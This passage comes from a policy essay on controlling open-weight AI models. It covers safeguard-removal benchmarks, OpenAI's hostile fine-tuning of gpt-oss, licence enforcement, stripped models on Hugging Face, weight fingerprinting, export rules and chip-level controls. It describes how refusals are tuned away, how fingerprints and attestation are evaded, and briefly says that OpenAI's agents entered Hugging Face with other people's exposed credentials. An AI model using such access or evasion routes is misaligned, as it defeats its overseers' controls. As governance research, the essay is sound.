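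Part of the trouble was that everyone tested differently. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models, five with built-in defences, against the same nine kinds of tampering. It scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, according to how fully and convincingly the model complied, and required a modified model to keep at least 90% of its original score on a general knowledge test. Without that condition, the results can overstate the danger. One Qwen model became very compliant under unrestricted tampering, but its general knowledge score fell from 59% to 18%, so it would not have been much use to a criminal.

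With the condition in place, every one of the 21 models could still be pushed above 0.74. TAR, the defence that lowered the worst score most, lowered it by 0.12, but it damaged the model even before any attack. The defended model scored about 18% on general knowledge, against 45% for the undefended one. When Hossain and colleagues applied seven defences themselves to three models, most made almost no difference to the average result of a malicious attack. Nearly all of these results come from models of up to 8 billion parameters, though in early trials two larger models, with 32 and 70 billion, were just as easy to tamper with.

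The defences did better against weak attacks. After some tuning, one of them cut a Qwen model's score under a much weaker attack from 0.56 to 0.07. This protection may be worth having because careful operators can weaken a model's refusals by accident, but it does little to stop an operator who intends to remove the safeguard. Present evidence suggests that filtering works better against such operators, though Hossain and colleagues did not include it in their comparison.

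### Testing the model that a hostile operator would have

A developer that releases a model operators can modify is in effect also releasing the versions they can make from it. Most developers nevertheless test only the version they publish and report how often it refuses harmful requests. This can reveal little about what a modified version could do. For example, the finished gpt-oss model scored zero on one set of written questions about biological threats because it refused to answer, but a copy that OpenAI had trained to comply and to do well at biology beat the human experts' score.

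Wallace and colleagues made that copy when they tried to make the model as dangerous as they could before its release. They imagined an attacker with technical skill, good infrastructure, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could not train such a model from scratch but could train an existing one further. They then did what such an attacker might do, using OpenAI's own best methods. They reduced refusals to nearly zero without harming the model's general ability, and made one copy as good as possible at biology, with web browsing, and another at hacking.

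OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) addresses whether an attacker could modify the model to reach the company's "High" capability level in biology, chemistry or hacking, and whether the release would significantly advance what open models can do in biology. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the modified model stayed below High. In biology, it scored below o3, a closed model that OpenAI also rated below High, on all but one of the company's own tests. It answered questions about laboratory work very well but was worse than experts at finding errors in a protocol.

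Hostile fine-tuning before release is the right test because it measures what the developer is about to make permanently available. Refusals that the developer's own staff can remove in an afternoon don't count as safeguards under this test, but gaps in the model's knowledge count fully if the staff can't fill them even with a large budget. Casper and colleagues know of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer reported such tests before release.

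Like any such test, however, this one gives only a lower bound on what the model can do, based on what testers could achieve at the time. Operators will have years to try to get more from the same weights. A developer should therefore want a margin below the threshold, and OpenAI did not say how large it meant its margin to be. The test also covered only the dangers OpenAI chose. It left out self-improvement, which the company considered far from the High level, and self-replication, which it had moved off its list of tracked risks a few months before.

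### Marginal risk

OpenAI's question about advancing open models concerns marginal risk, the harm that a release adds to what people could do anyway:

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

The second term includes everything already available, such as other open models, closed models that people can trick, search engines and textbooks. Wallace and colleagues gave this comparison more weight than OpenAI had for earlier models, because they could do so little after release. They found that on most biology tests some other open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. The modified copy did somewhat better, scoring about 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek's R1 in a set of outside tests. But R1 had not received the same hostile training, so the real difference was probably smaller.

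The harm a release adds also depends on how soon another developer would publish an equally capable model anyway. If the model would add harm at a rate of h per month and its equivalent would arrive in T months, the release adds roughly h × T. For a model that matches its rivals, T is zero, and withholding it only deprives its users. For a model well ahead of the field, T might be six months or a year, or longer if withholding the model also slows rivals who would have learned from it.

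I would be more comfortable with this reasoning if only one developer used it.

Suppose ten releases in a row each raise an attacker's chance of success by 3 percentage points over the best previous open model. Each developer can truthfully say its own release added little, but together the releases raise the attacker's chance by 30 points. A fixed ceiling guards against this, so OpenAI's other question, about the High level, matters even when a release adds little risk over existing open models.

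### The dispute over open release

In the summer of 2026, the White House was reportedly considering a ban on Chinese open-weight models. On July 24, a group of companies responded with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counts 235 signatories and interprets the letter as an attempt to prevent restrictions justified on safety grounds. Nvidia and Meta signed early. Google and OpenAI signed over the following weekend, although they sell mostly closed models. Axios (2026) noted that Anthropic had not signed.

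The letter's signatories argue that open weights let startups, universities and public bodies build on advanced models without paying frontier prices, and that competition spreads the gains more widely. Customers who run the model themselves keep control of their data and can't be locked in to one supplier. For a hospital with patient records, control of the data may determine whether it can use AI at all. The signatories also argue that open weights improve safety, because closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect, relying on a few of them creates single points of failure, and defenders need models as capable as the attackers'.

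Many of these companies make money from open models by selling chips or hosting, and the Center for AI Safety points out that several of them use Chinese open models. Their financial interest doesn't make their arguments wrong. Research on safeguards depends on open weights, and Hossain and colleagues could tamper with 21 models only because the weights were public. Gated access could support some of this work, but the developer would then decide who could test its models.

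The signatories concede that released weights are beyond the developer's control and that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse", but they argue that defenders benefit too. The Center for AI Safety replies that attackers generally have the advantage, and gives the example of a released pathogen. A model might help to design a vaccine, but many people would die before anyone could make and distribute it.

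The balance looks less one-sided in hacking, where defenders can sometimes respond within hours, as Hugging Face did in July with an open model. The best recent evidence on attackers comes from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which in November reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. According to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the agency attributed the falling cost of attacks largely to hacking software "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". It added that the attackers were exploiting no new kinds of weakness and that the tools gave them no abilities beyond those of a typical attacker.

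Both camps can cite this report, because criminals are now getting help from open models and, through resellers, from closed ones. Since the attacks are of familiar types, a test like OpenAI's, which compares what models can do, might have found almost no marginal risk in any of the models involved. The harm came from speed, persistence and low cost. To estimate that harm before release, a developer would have to predict how many more attacks people will carry out when each one costs a tenth as much, which none of the tests on gpt-oss addressed.

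*Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers of openness based on a model's demonstrated safety and its risk in context. An approach like this seems right. For the many models that only match what is already public, the benefits of release are large and withholding protects almost nobody. The argument for waiting is strongest for the first open model with some dangerous ability, above all in biology, where developing a defence takes months or years. Its developer can't excuse the release by citing a rival's model, and the release would give every later developer that excuse.

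## Licences, model hubs and records of descent

A developer can't take back weights it has published, but it can attach a licence, a legal document stating what recipients may do with them. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025) reports that almost 650,000 of the 1.7 million models on Hugging Face had a licence in May 2025. Of those, 61.5% used a standard open-source licence, which allows any use. Another 12.1% used a licence with behavioural-use clauses, which forbid particular uses such as harassment or making malware. Models with these clauses made up fewer than one in twenty of all the models on the site.

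These clauses seem to cover a shrinking share of model downloads. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) studied Hugging Face's download history and had people check the details of the most popular models. Among those popular models, the ones with an acceptable-use policy accounted for 14.5% of downloads in 2023 and 9.7% in 2025.

### How the terms are supposed to travel

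Google has no direct contact with most of the people who run Gemma, its open-weight model. Gemma's licence bans some uses, including sexually explicit chatbots, and requires anyone who passes on the model or a derivative to pass on the licence too. Suppose firm A downloads Gemma, fine-tunes it and gives the result to firm B, which compresses it for firm C. If A and B both comply with the licence, C receives Google's terms with the compressed model, even though Google has never seen that model.

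A licence condition is a weak control gate because each operator decides for itself whether it meets the condition, and nobody has to approve. It also depends on every firm in the chain passing on the licence terms.

Many derivative models don't keep their parent's licence. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) mapped the family trees of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, using the parent that each derivative declares. One tree, descended from an IBM model, has 147 members over five generations. The licence changed in 15% of the 320,065 links between parent and child, and most changes were from restrictive licences towards permissive ones. When a child of a Gemma model had a different licence, the new licence was most often Apache 2.0 or MIT, two open-source licences without use restrictions.

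The terms are even less likely to be kept when a programmer builds a model into an application. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, collected data on 1.6 million models and searched for the popular ones in software on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They found nearly 140,000 projects whose code loaded one of the models. In 35.5% of 362,424 links between a model and a project, the project's licence dropped restrictions that came with the model. Projects kept licences written for AI models, which usually restrict how a model is used, only 0.4% of the time.

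The 35.5% depends heavily on what counts as a violation. Two other sets of compatibility rules, which largely leave out AI licences, flag only 3.2% and 1.1% of links. Jewitt and colleagues also note that a project may put its own code under a different licence as long as it includes the model's terms. Many of these projects presumably just name a model for the user's computer to download from Hugging Face, where the original licence is still displayed. The audit therefore shows how often a project's licence would mislead its users about the model's restrictions, but not how often anyone breaks those restrictions. McDuff and colleagues call the tools for detecting such breaches "severely lacking".

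A second audit checked compliance with an easier obligation. Permissive licences such as MIT let people do almost anything with a model, but anyone who redistributes it has to include the licence text and the copyright notice. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) examined 4,077 models with a permissive label and found that 95.8% lacked the full licence text. Only 3.2% had both the text and a copyright notice. When a model had both, applications that used it kept the notice 5.75% of the time.

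Hardly anyone gains by leaving out licence text, so most of these omissions must be careless. Hugging Face's design may encourage them. Projects on GitHub customarily include a licence file, and 74.2% of the applications in the audit had the required text and a notice for their own code. On Hugging Face, the licence is usually just a label in the model's description. Among the site's 15 most-followed organisations in the audit, 7 of 462 models and datasets had both the text and the notice.

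Well-known companies have also dropped licence terms. According to Recording Law's *AI Model Licensing*, in March 2026 the coding company Cursor launched a feature using Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 without crediting it, and Rakuten deleted the licence file from a model it had built on DeepSeek V3. *Software Licensing Beyond the Source Code* (Yuskeselieva, 2026) argues that cloud services make this problem worse, because customers who use an open-weight model through them still have legal obligations but may never see the licence.

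### Whether a court would enforce them

A contract binds only those who agreed to it, whereas someone who copies a novel without permission infringes its copyright even if they have never dealt with the author. If copyright protects Gemma's weights, Google can act against firm C even when B never forwarded the terms. Otherwise, it may have a claim only against A.

Henderson and Lemley (2024) argue in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* that American copyright law probably doesn't protect model weights. Copyright requires a human author, and although people choose the training data and methods, an automated process sets the weights. Weights are also functional, and copyright doesn't cover procedures. Developers probably own the code they wrote to run the model, but an operator can run the weights with other code. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream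 Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) also considers copyright in weights unlikely, and reports that there was no settled precedent as of August 2026.

European courts disagree on whether a model's weights contain copies of the works it was trained on, though neither answer makes the developer the owner of the weights. A Munich court held in July 2026 that weights can contain such copies, according to Reed Smith's *GEMA notches a second transatlantic AI copyright win in Germany*. London's High Court has held that they don't, according to The Decoder's *German court deepens the split on AI and copyright*.

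Without copyright, a developer has to rely on contract. Anyone who downloads Llama from Meta's official page must first accept Meta's terms, and American courts usually treat that as an agreement. But people regularly re-upload models with the terms altered or missing, and whoever downloads such a copy hasn't agreed to the developer's terms. Passing on the original terms may not help much either. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) describes an argument that recipients have no duty to enforce the restrictions against those they pass the model to, and that the developer can't sue later recipients.

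An American court may refuse to enforce even a clear agreement, because federal copyright law overrides some contract claims that closely resemble copyright claims. Genius, a website where fans transcribe song lyrics, sued Google for copying its transcriptions in breach of its terms of service. Genius didn't own the lyrics, and a federal appeals court rejected the claim because Genius was seeking control over copying that only copyright law can give. Other appeals courts follow a 1996 decision under which copyright law almost never overrides a contract, so the outcome depends partly on where the developer sues.

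Henderson and Lemley think narrow bans on harmful use are more likely to be enforceable than bans on copying or on building competing products. This is a problem for using licences as a control gate, which has to restrict copying as well as use.

Developers have barely tested whether they can enforce their licence terms. After Llama's weights spread online in 2023, Meta sent takedown requests to sites hosting unofficial copies, then gave up as the copies multiplied and recipients contested the requests. By December 2024, Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had gone to court to enforce responsible-use terms, although people were openly breaking them by using image models to make sexual images of others without consent. San Francisco's City Attorney sued the owners of websites that made such images, but under public law. Henderson and Lemley would prefer legislators to decide which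 uses of AI to ban, partly because private terms can deter honest research and shut out competitors.

California's AI Transparency Act requires a developer to revoke a licence within 96 hours of learning that a licensee has removed the system's ability to label its output as AI-generated. A licensee of an open-weight model, however, would still have the model file after the licence was revoked.

Licences probably still influence companies that have lawyers and a reputation to protect. They also give model hubs a reason to refuse an upload.

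### What a hub can do without a court

A model hub runs its own servers, so it can refuse to host a file whether or not anyone owns the copyright, and it can put conditions on downloads. On Hugging Face, users must accept terms before downloading some models, and for some of these they must also share information about themselves. Longpre and colleagues found that models with either kind of gate made up about 3.6% of downloads in their sample in 2025. A developer can learn from such a gate who took a copy from the official page, but not what happened to the copy afterwards. Anyone who gets through can upload an ungated copy, which stays up until the hub notices it.

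A hub could also verify identities. Checking uploaders would achieve more than checking downloaders, because one uploader can supply thousands of people. It would also keep banned uploaders from just opening new accounts. But some people have good reasons to publish anonymously, and others would move to a hub that doesn't check.

Better labels would take less work. Hugging Face could reject uploads that lack the full licence text and compare each model's licence with that of its declared parent. Jewitt and colleagues built a prototype that makes this kind of comparison, and it could suggest a compatible licence for 86.4% of the conflicts between models and applications. Warnings might therefore fix much of the careless relabelling, but they wouldn't stop anyone who drops the terms on purpose.

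Removal is the strongest measure, but a hub must first find the models that break its rules. Casper and colleagues report that hubs can struggle to do this. Testing each model takes a lot of resources, and users keep uploading new ones.

### Models with their safeguards removed

The most detailed evidence on removal concerns models modified to stop refusing harmful requests. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) searched Hugging Face for such models published between January 2024 and early March 2026. It found 3,471 originals and 8,164 compressed versions, or about 2.4 per original.

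One group of people removes safeguards, and a mostly different group distributes the results. At least 1,055 accounts published originals, and 61% of these published only one. At least 1,011 accounts repackaged models, including only 24% of the accounts that published originals. Repackaging is highly concentrated, with three accounts producing 52% of the compressed versions and the largest of them producing 36%.

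Deleting an original model has little effect once others have repackaged it. Other people had published about 1,800 compressed versions of one account's 192 originals, and there are also copies on Ollama, a separate hub that Hugging Face doesn't control. The second-largest repackager had published 936 compressed models. Its profile and models have disappeared from Hugging Face since the study collected its data, but copies remain elsewhere, according to 10a Labs. Accounts published about 89 new originals a month until November 2025, when the work became much easier to automate, and about 338 a month after that.

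Because repackaging is concentrated in a few accounts, hubs could remove many compressed versions by acting against those accounts. If Hugging Face removed everything from the top three repackagers, it would lose about half of the compressed versions it hosted, whereas removing the 22 most prolific makers of originals would eliminate only 31% of the originals. 10a Labs also found signs that use of these models depends more on convenience than on supply. It identified 1,643 applications on GitHub that use or recommend the models, and classified a quarter of them as explicitly malicious. The rest could serve good or bad purposes. The number of new applications began to climb in mid-2025, months before the jump in new originals, as Ollama was making models easier to install. Instructions for 43% of the applications mention Ollama, and those for 14% mention direct downloads from Hugging Face.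 A single model family, which people can install from Ollama with one command, powers 30% of the applications.

Hubs could therefore make these models much less convenient for casual users, though not for determined ones. The effect might not last, because if the largest repackager closed its partly automated service, which takes public requests, someone else could set up another. The three accounts dominate because people find them useful, and nothing suggests that their work is hard to copy.

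A ban on repackagers would also hurt people who have nothing to do with stripped models. The third-largest account has converted more than 26,000 models, and only 6% of its output lacks safeguards. Longpre and colleagues found that three groups specialising in repackaging accounted for more than 22% of recent downloads on Hugging Face, mostly because they make large models practical to run. A hub could instead require high-volume repackagers to screen what they convert. It would still have to decide how to treat security researchers, who sometimes need a model that doesn't refuse, as Hugging Face's own team did in July.

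The counts are rough. An AI model sorted the search results, and nobody checked its decisions by hand. The search also left out Chinese hubs and private collections, so the overall supply may be less concentrated than it looks on Hugging Face. Models with their safeguards removed do not always comply with unsafe requests, and 10a Labs cites an earlier study in which such models complied with 74.1% of them.

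### What the records contain

To apply a rule to a model's derivatives, a hub must be able to identify them. Hugging Face lets uploaders name a model's parent, but *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) notes that this is optional and that the site cannot verify what they enter. Of 1.9 million models in August 2025, 29.6% had a parent listed and 7.1% had their training data listed, according to Jewitt and colleagues. Some of the models with no parent listed have none, because their makers trained them from scratch.

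*Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community* (2026) describes a larger attempt to reconstruct the family network from 2.56 million records. The reconstruction had to combine several fields because no single one was complete. Models can also have more than one parent. Nvidia's Eagle2.5-8B, for example, descends from both a Google model and one of Alibaba's Qwen models. If the parents' terms differ, a derivative has to satisfy both sets.

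The records become less detailed with each generation. Laufer and colleagues found that a parent's model card, the page that describes it, is on average about twice as long as its child's, and that about 30% of derivatives have cards containing a phrase such as "automatically generated". In the tags and other data that Hugging Face stores for each model, two models fine-tuned from the same parent resembled each other more than either resembled the parent. Random changes would have left each model closer to the parent than to the other, so fine-tuners must tend to make the same changes.

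Missing records are a safety problem as well as a legal one. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees* cites evidence that jailbreak prompts written for a base model work better on its fine-tuned descendants than prompts written for unrelated models. It also cites a backdoor-detection method that needs the base model's weights. An operator that doesn't know its model's ancestry can't tell whether a warning about a particular base model applies to its own. Rana and Singh call for lineage records that also cover an agent's prompts, memories and tools, which even a complete family tree on Hugging Face would not include.

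### Tracing a model from its weights

Investigators can also look for a parent in the weights themselves. Training starts from random numbers, so two models trained separately end up with unrelated weights even if they have the same design. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly. If x and y are lists of weights taken from the same positions in two models, an investigator can compare them with the cosine

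cos(x, y) = (x · y) / (|x| |y|)

which is close to 1 if one model descends from the other with few changes and close to 0 if they are unrelated.

In *modelDNA*, Bin Adil and Aamir (2026) turned this into a tool that anyone can run on a laptop. For each type of weight matrix in each layer, it reads about half a million numbers from fixed positions. For a model with 7 billion parameters, this takes about two minutes and requires 100 to 300 megabytes instead of the full 15 gigabytes. A compressed copy of one Mistral model had a cosine of 0.998 with its parent and 0.003 with an unrelated model of the same shape. The tool combines the cosine with three other comparisons, such as how the spread of the weights varies from layer to layer, to estimate the probability of descent. It reports a match at 90% or above and an inconclusive result between 50% and 90%.

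In a test on 13 models with well-documented origins, the tool picked the right parent out of eight candidates every time. It made no false matches among 107 unrelated pairs, but that result is consistent with a true false-match rate of up to about 3%. Hugging Face had 2.9 million models in July 2026, so at that rate a full scan could falsely flag tens of thousands of them. A hub should have a person review each match before acting on it.

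Merged models are harder to trace because their weights are a blend of several parents:

y ≈ α₁x₁ + α₂x₂ + …, where the α's add up to 1

The parents are often fine-tuned versions of the same base model and therefore almost identical, which makes it hard to work out the proportions directly. Bin Adil and Aamir first subtract the base model from every model. This leaves the changes made by fine-tuning, which usually differ enough to tell apart. For a model blended from three parents in proportions of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, the method recovered 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. However, the investigator has to supply the list of possible parents. When one model's true parent was missing from the list, the method gave a grandparent a share of 0.44.

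The table shows how the tool copes with different changes to a model.

| Change to the model | What the tool can find |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | The parent |
| Compression | Usually the parent, but it may mistake a heavily compressed original for a fine-tuned version |
| Merging | The proportions, if the investigator lists the right parents |
| Adding layers | No match, even when the parent is on the list |
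| Deliberately rearranging the weights | Possibly the parent, but only one of the four comparisons still works |
| Distillation | Nothing, because the new model shares no weights with the old one |

Heavy compression is a particular problem for hubs that want to catch models whose safeguards have been removed. Removing a model's refusals may change the weights very little, and most of the copies that 10a Labs counted are compressed. The tool could link such a copy to the Llama family, for example, but might not distinguish the ordinary Llama from a version without safeguards, so a hub would still have to test how the model behaves.

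*Training Leaves Traces* (2026) describes another method, which works better on disguised models. It still identified descendants after the researchers rewrote the weights without changing the model's behaviour. But it can't show which of two related models came first, or who owns either.

This kind of evidence has already been used in a public dispute. In July 2025 an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between patterns in the weights of Huawei's Pangu Pro and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Unrelated models typically score between 0.3 and 0.7. Huawei denied deriving its model from Qwen, the group's analysis went offline, and no neutral party could repeat it. Bin Adil and Aamir published their tool and data partly so that outsiders could check such claims. The tool requires access to the weights, so outsiders can't use it on a model that a company offers only through its own servers.

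Developers could make models easier to trace by planting a watermark, a hidden pattern in a model's weights or behaviour, before release. Casper and colleagues report that common modifications such as fine-tuning, compression and merging can make current watermarks undetectable. Cryptographic proofs that a model went through a particular training process would be more reliable, but they take far too much computing power for large models. Casper and colleagues found no mention of provenance measures in the documentation of ten widely downloaded open-weight model families.

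Scale is less of an obstacle when a hub compares uploads with a limited set of base models. Bin Adil and Aamir store fingerprints of 37 base models in a 57-megabyte file. At two minutes per model, checking all 2.9 million models on Hugging Face would take one machine about 11 years, or 40 machines about 100 days, though larger models would take longer. Comparing every model with every other would reveal descent from lesser-known derivatives, but Casper and colleagues consider this still impractical.

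All these methods identify a model rather than the person who holds it. Every copy of the same file has the same fingerprint, so a match can't show who made the copy, how many others exist or where they are running. A hub also can't scan a modified model if the operator that downloaded and changed it never uploads the result.

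## Cloud providers and chips as points of control

A hub can't find a modified model that nobody uploads, but the operator still needs hardware to run it. Weights are easy to copy and hide, while the machines that run the largest models are expensive, use a lot of electricity and come from a handful of manufacturers. Each machine also has an owner with an address and a bank account. A government or a cloud company can therefore deny computing power to an operator who ignores every licence, even if it never finds the weights. How many operators this affects depends on how much hardware their models need.

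### What it takes to run a model

The main constraint is memory, because a chip works quickly only on weights stored close to it. For a model with N parameters, each taking up b bytes, a rough estimate is

memory ≈ 1.2 × N × b

The extra 20% leaves room for the text the model is working on, though long conversations need more. The largest open-weight models have nearly 3 trillion parameters. Compressed to half a byte per parameter, such a model needs about 1.8 terabytes of memory. Nvidia's H200 data-centre chip has 141 gigabytes, so the model needs at least 13 chips, which in practice means two eight-chip servers. The table applies the same compression to smaller models.

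| Parameters | Memory | Sufficient hardware | Can a hardware gate reach the operator? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly 3 trillion (frontier class) | 1,800 GB | Two servers with eight H200s each | Usually, because the operator must rent or buy data-centre machines |
| 122 billion (mid-sized) | 73 GB | One data-centre chip, or a high-end desktop computer | Mainly if the operator rents |
| 27 billion (small) | 16 GB | A Mac Mini | Hardly ever |
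| 9 billion (very small) | 5 GB | A laptop | No |

*Is Decentralized AI Governable?* (Hu and Rong, 2026) gives the Mac Mini as an example of a machine whose workload no central authority can see. A model of that size spread through three machines in the Palisade test.

An operator without AI chips may still be able to run even the largest models, but slowly. Many of these models use only part of their weights for each word, so the operator can keep the weights in the ordinary memory of a big server. Hardware gates are therefore better at limiting how much an operator can do with a model than at preventing all use, because one slow copy is hard to stop but running ten thousand agents at once takes a great many chips.

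### Customer checks at a cloud provider

Suppose a company registered in Malaysia asks a cloud provider for 800 H100s, the chip that preceded the H200, for three months. The provider must first establish who the customer is. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a rule listing what American providers should collect from foreign customers, including their name, address, means of payment, email address, telephone number and internet addresses. The Malaysian company may belong to one in Shenzhen, so the provider must also ask who ultimately owns it. The provider then checks the names against government lists of people and companies it may not serve.

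Next, the provider looks at the size and purpose of the order. Under the 2024 proposal, the provider would have to file a report if it knew that a foreign customer was training a large AI model that could help with malicious hacking. Running a finished model would not trigger a report, so the proposal did little about operators who download one.

What the provider can see after that depends on what it rents out. A provider that hosts the model can log prompts and outputs. One that rents out bare machines can see how many chips the customer uses, for how long, and how much data goes in and out. From this it can often guess whether the customer is training a model or running one, but it generally can't tell which weights the customer has loaded, whether anyone has removed their safeguards, or what the agents are doing. Some chips also encrypt the customer's work while it is running, which banks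 and hospitals have good reasons to want, and this keeps out even the provider's administrators.

If something looks wrong, the provider can ask questions, report the customer or suspend the account. Suspension stops every copy running on that account, which the maker of an open-weight model can't do. But the provider has checked only the account holder, who may be subletting the machines or may have had the password stolen. In July, OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face with other people's exposed credentials. An agent that did the same at a cloud provider would be using an account that had already passed the provider's checks.

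Small orders are also hard to screen, because a 27-billion-parameter model on a single rented chip looks like thousands of legitimate jobs. To catch it, providers would have to check every student and hobbyist who rents a chip, and they would still learn little about what any of them was running.

Governments can also make the buyer of the chips responsible for these checks. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs US export controls, began to consider certain chip sales to China case by case instead of presuming that it would refuse them (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). According to the text in the Federal Register (2026), the buyer must run "rigorous" customer checks to prevent unauthorised remote access, and a qualified outside laboratory must review every shipment before export. This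 leaves customer screening to the buyer, which earns money from every customer it accepts.

### The US rule on remote access

For years, Chinese companies that could not buy advanced American chips could legally rent them in other countries. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this to a 2009 opinion in which BIS decided that export law did not cover providing computing power over a network, a position it reaffirmed in 2014.

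A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 closes much of the gap by regulating the chips in data centres. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers an advanced AI chip now needs a licence if they know it will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

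"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it works on. An H100 manages about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which comes to roughly 15,800 units, so the threshold is about

12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

If the Malaysian company does belong to one in Shenzhen, its order for 800 H100s is just over the line.

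A threshold of this size mainly restricts training. DeepSeek reported that the main training of V3, its leading model at the end of 2024, took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which have the same peak speed as H100s. That would take five months on 760 chips, and newer models need more. The same number of H200s, which also match H100s in peak speed, could run 47 copies of a 3-trillion-parameter model, and each copy can serve many users at once. An operator running a few copies of someone else's model is therefore far below the threshold.

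Several provisions make the rule harder to avoid. Data centres that pool their work over a network count as one. A data centre may also need a licence later, if it starts serving Chinese customers above the threshold after its chips have arrived. Data centres that already do so have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get one. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States. US export law treats wilful avoidance of facts as knowledge, so a seller can't protect itself by not asking who the customers are. It is less clear what would happen if a developer rented 700 chips from each of several unrelated providers and connected them itself.

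The same rule formally removes the export-control category for AI model weights. The Biden administration created that category in January 2025 as part of the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Trump administration declined to enforce.

The November rule is an odd way to control operators because it depends on where a company has its headquarters, not on what the company does with a model. It does not affect a criminal group in Europe, for example. However, Chinese companies develop many of the strongest open-weight models, so the rule could delay the release of new ones, which no licence or hub can do.

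The early evidence of such a delay comes from the companies. *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (Chan, 2026) quotes Tencent's president, Martin Lau, as saying that the rule "sets everyone back in China" and would probably affect the training schedule of Tencent's next models. Alibaba warned that its data-centre plans abroad might suffer. Chan also cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that rented chips overseas could supply about a third of China's AI computing by the end of 2027. If a developer lost a third of its chips and changed nothing else, a four-month training run would take six months.

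Both companies commented within days of the rule's publication, before the 90 days had run out or anyone could observe a delayed model. Developers may get licences, train more efficiently or use Chinese chips. Lau expects Chinese companies to depend on domestic chips in the long run. That would weaken the gate, because American officials would have less control over the hardware.

### Controls built into the chip

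Export officials and cloud providers rely on records of where chips are and who uses them, which people can falsify. Hardware-enabled mechanisms move some of the checking into the chip. The table compares four of these mechanisms.

| Mechanism | What goes in | What is the check? | What happens on failure | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location verification | A timed message from a server at a known place | Whether the chip's signed reply arrives fast enough | An investigation, or a shutdown under stricter designs | Feasible according to some, untested according to others |
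| Expiring licence | A signed permit for one chip, with a time limit or an allowance of computation | Whether the signature is valid and the permit has not run out | The chip slows down or stops | The parts exist, but nobody requires it on AI chips |
| Attestation | A signed list of the software the chip has loaded | Whether the list matches approved software | The other party withholds data, keys or service | In commercial use |
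| Flexible guarantees | A set of rules and a record of the chip's work | Whether a job complies with the rules | The device refuses the job, and disables itself if someone tampers with it | A proposal |

Location verification works because no signal travels faster than light. If a reply takes time t to come back and c is the speed of light, the chip's distance d from the server satisfies

d ≤ c × t / 2

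Suppose a server in Singapore sends a message to a chip and gets a reply in 3 milliseconds. Light travels 300 kilometres per millisecond and the signal has to go both ways, so the chip is at most 450 kilometres away. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, would need at least 17 milliseconds to reply. A smuggler can delay a reply but can't make it travel faster than light, so a distant chip can't appear to be close. However, the method is too coarse to distinguish Singapore from Kuala Lumpur, and a slow reply may only be due to a congested network.

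The reply also has to come from the right chip, so each chip signs its replies with a secret key. If a smuggler extracts the key, an ordinary computer in Singapore can answer in the chip's place. Customers also object on privacy grounds, because the messages reveal where they keep their machines.

An expiring licence would make a smuggled chip useless, whereas verification only shows that the chip has moved. The issuer signs a licence for a specific chip, and the chip counts down until the licence expires. A 30-day licence would give a smuggler up to a month of use. A one-day licence would reduce that to a day at most, but an outage at the issuer lasting more than a day would also stop chips in hospitals. Anyone who stole the signing key could license any chip.

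The issuer might also abuse its power, such as by refusing to renew the licences of a political opponent or a whole country. This worry already affects trade. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected tracking and remote-shutdown functions in its H20 chip, which Nvidia denied building. A more effective expiring licence gives other countries a stronger incentive to buy chips without one.

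Attestation is a chip's signed statement of what it is running. It builds on trusted computing, which *Governable AI* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes as well established. When a machine starts, a security chip hashes the first program before letting it run, then the operating system, then the applications. The machine can refuse to start unsigned software, or it can send the signed hashes to someone else, who decides whether to trust the machine.

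A hash of the weights could show that a machine is running an approved model, but it could not rule out a banned one, because any fine-tuning changes the hash. A gate based on attestation therefore has to list the models that may run, and operators would need to get even harmless derivatives added. The list would also have to cover the harness.

For a closed model, attestation can be powerful because the maker can withhold the key to the encrypted weights until the machine proves what it is running. An operator who has already downloaded open weights doesn't need a key, so attestation restricts that operator only if the chip blocks unapproved software or if others refuse to deal with machines that can't prove what they run.

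The operator may also own the machine and be able to open it. Wang and colleagues explicitly exclude physical attacks from their security analysis. In October 2025, researchers used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract attestation keys from servers with Intel processors, in an attack called TEE.fail. With such a key, an operator can sign false statements that look genuine.

### Flexible guarantees

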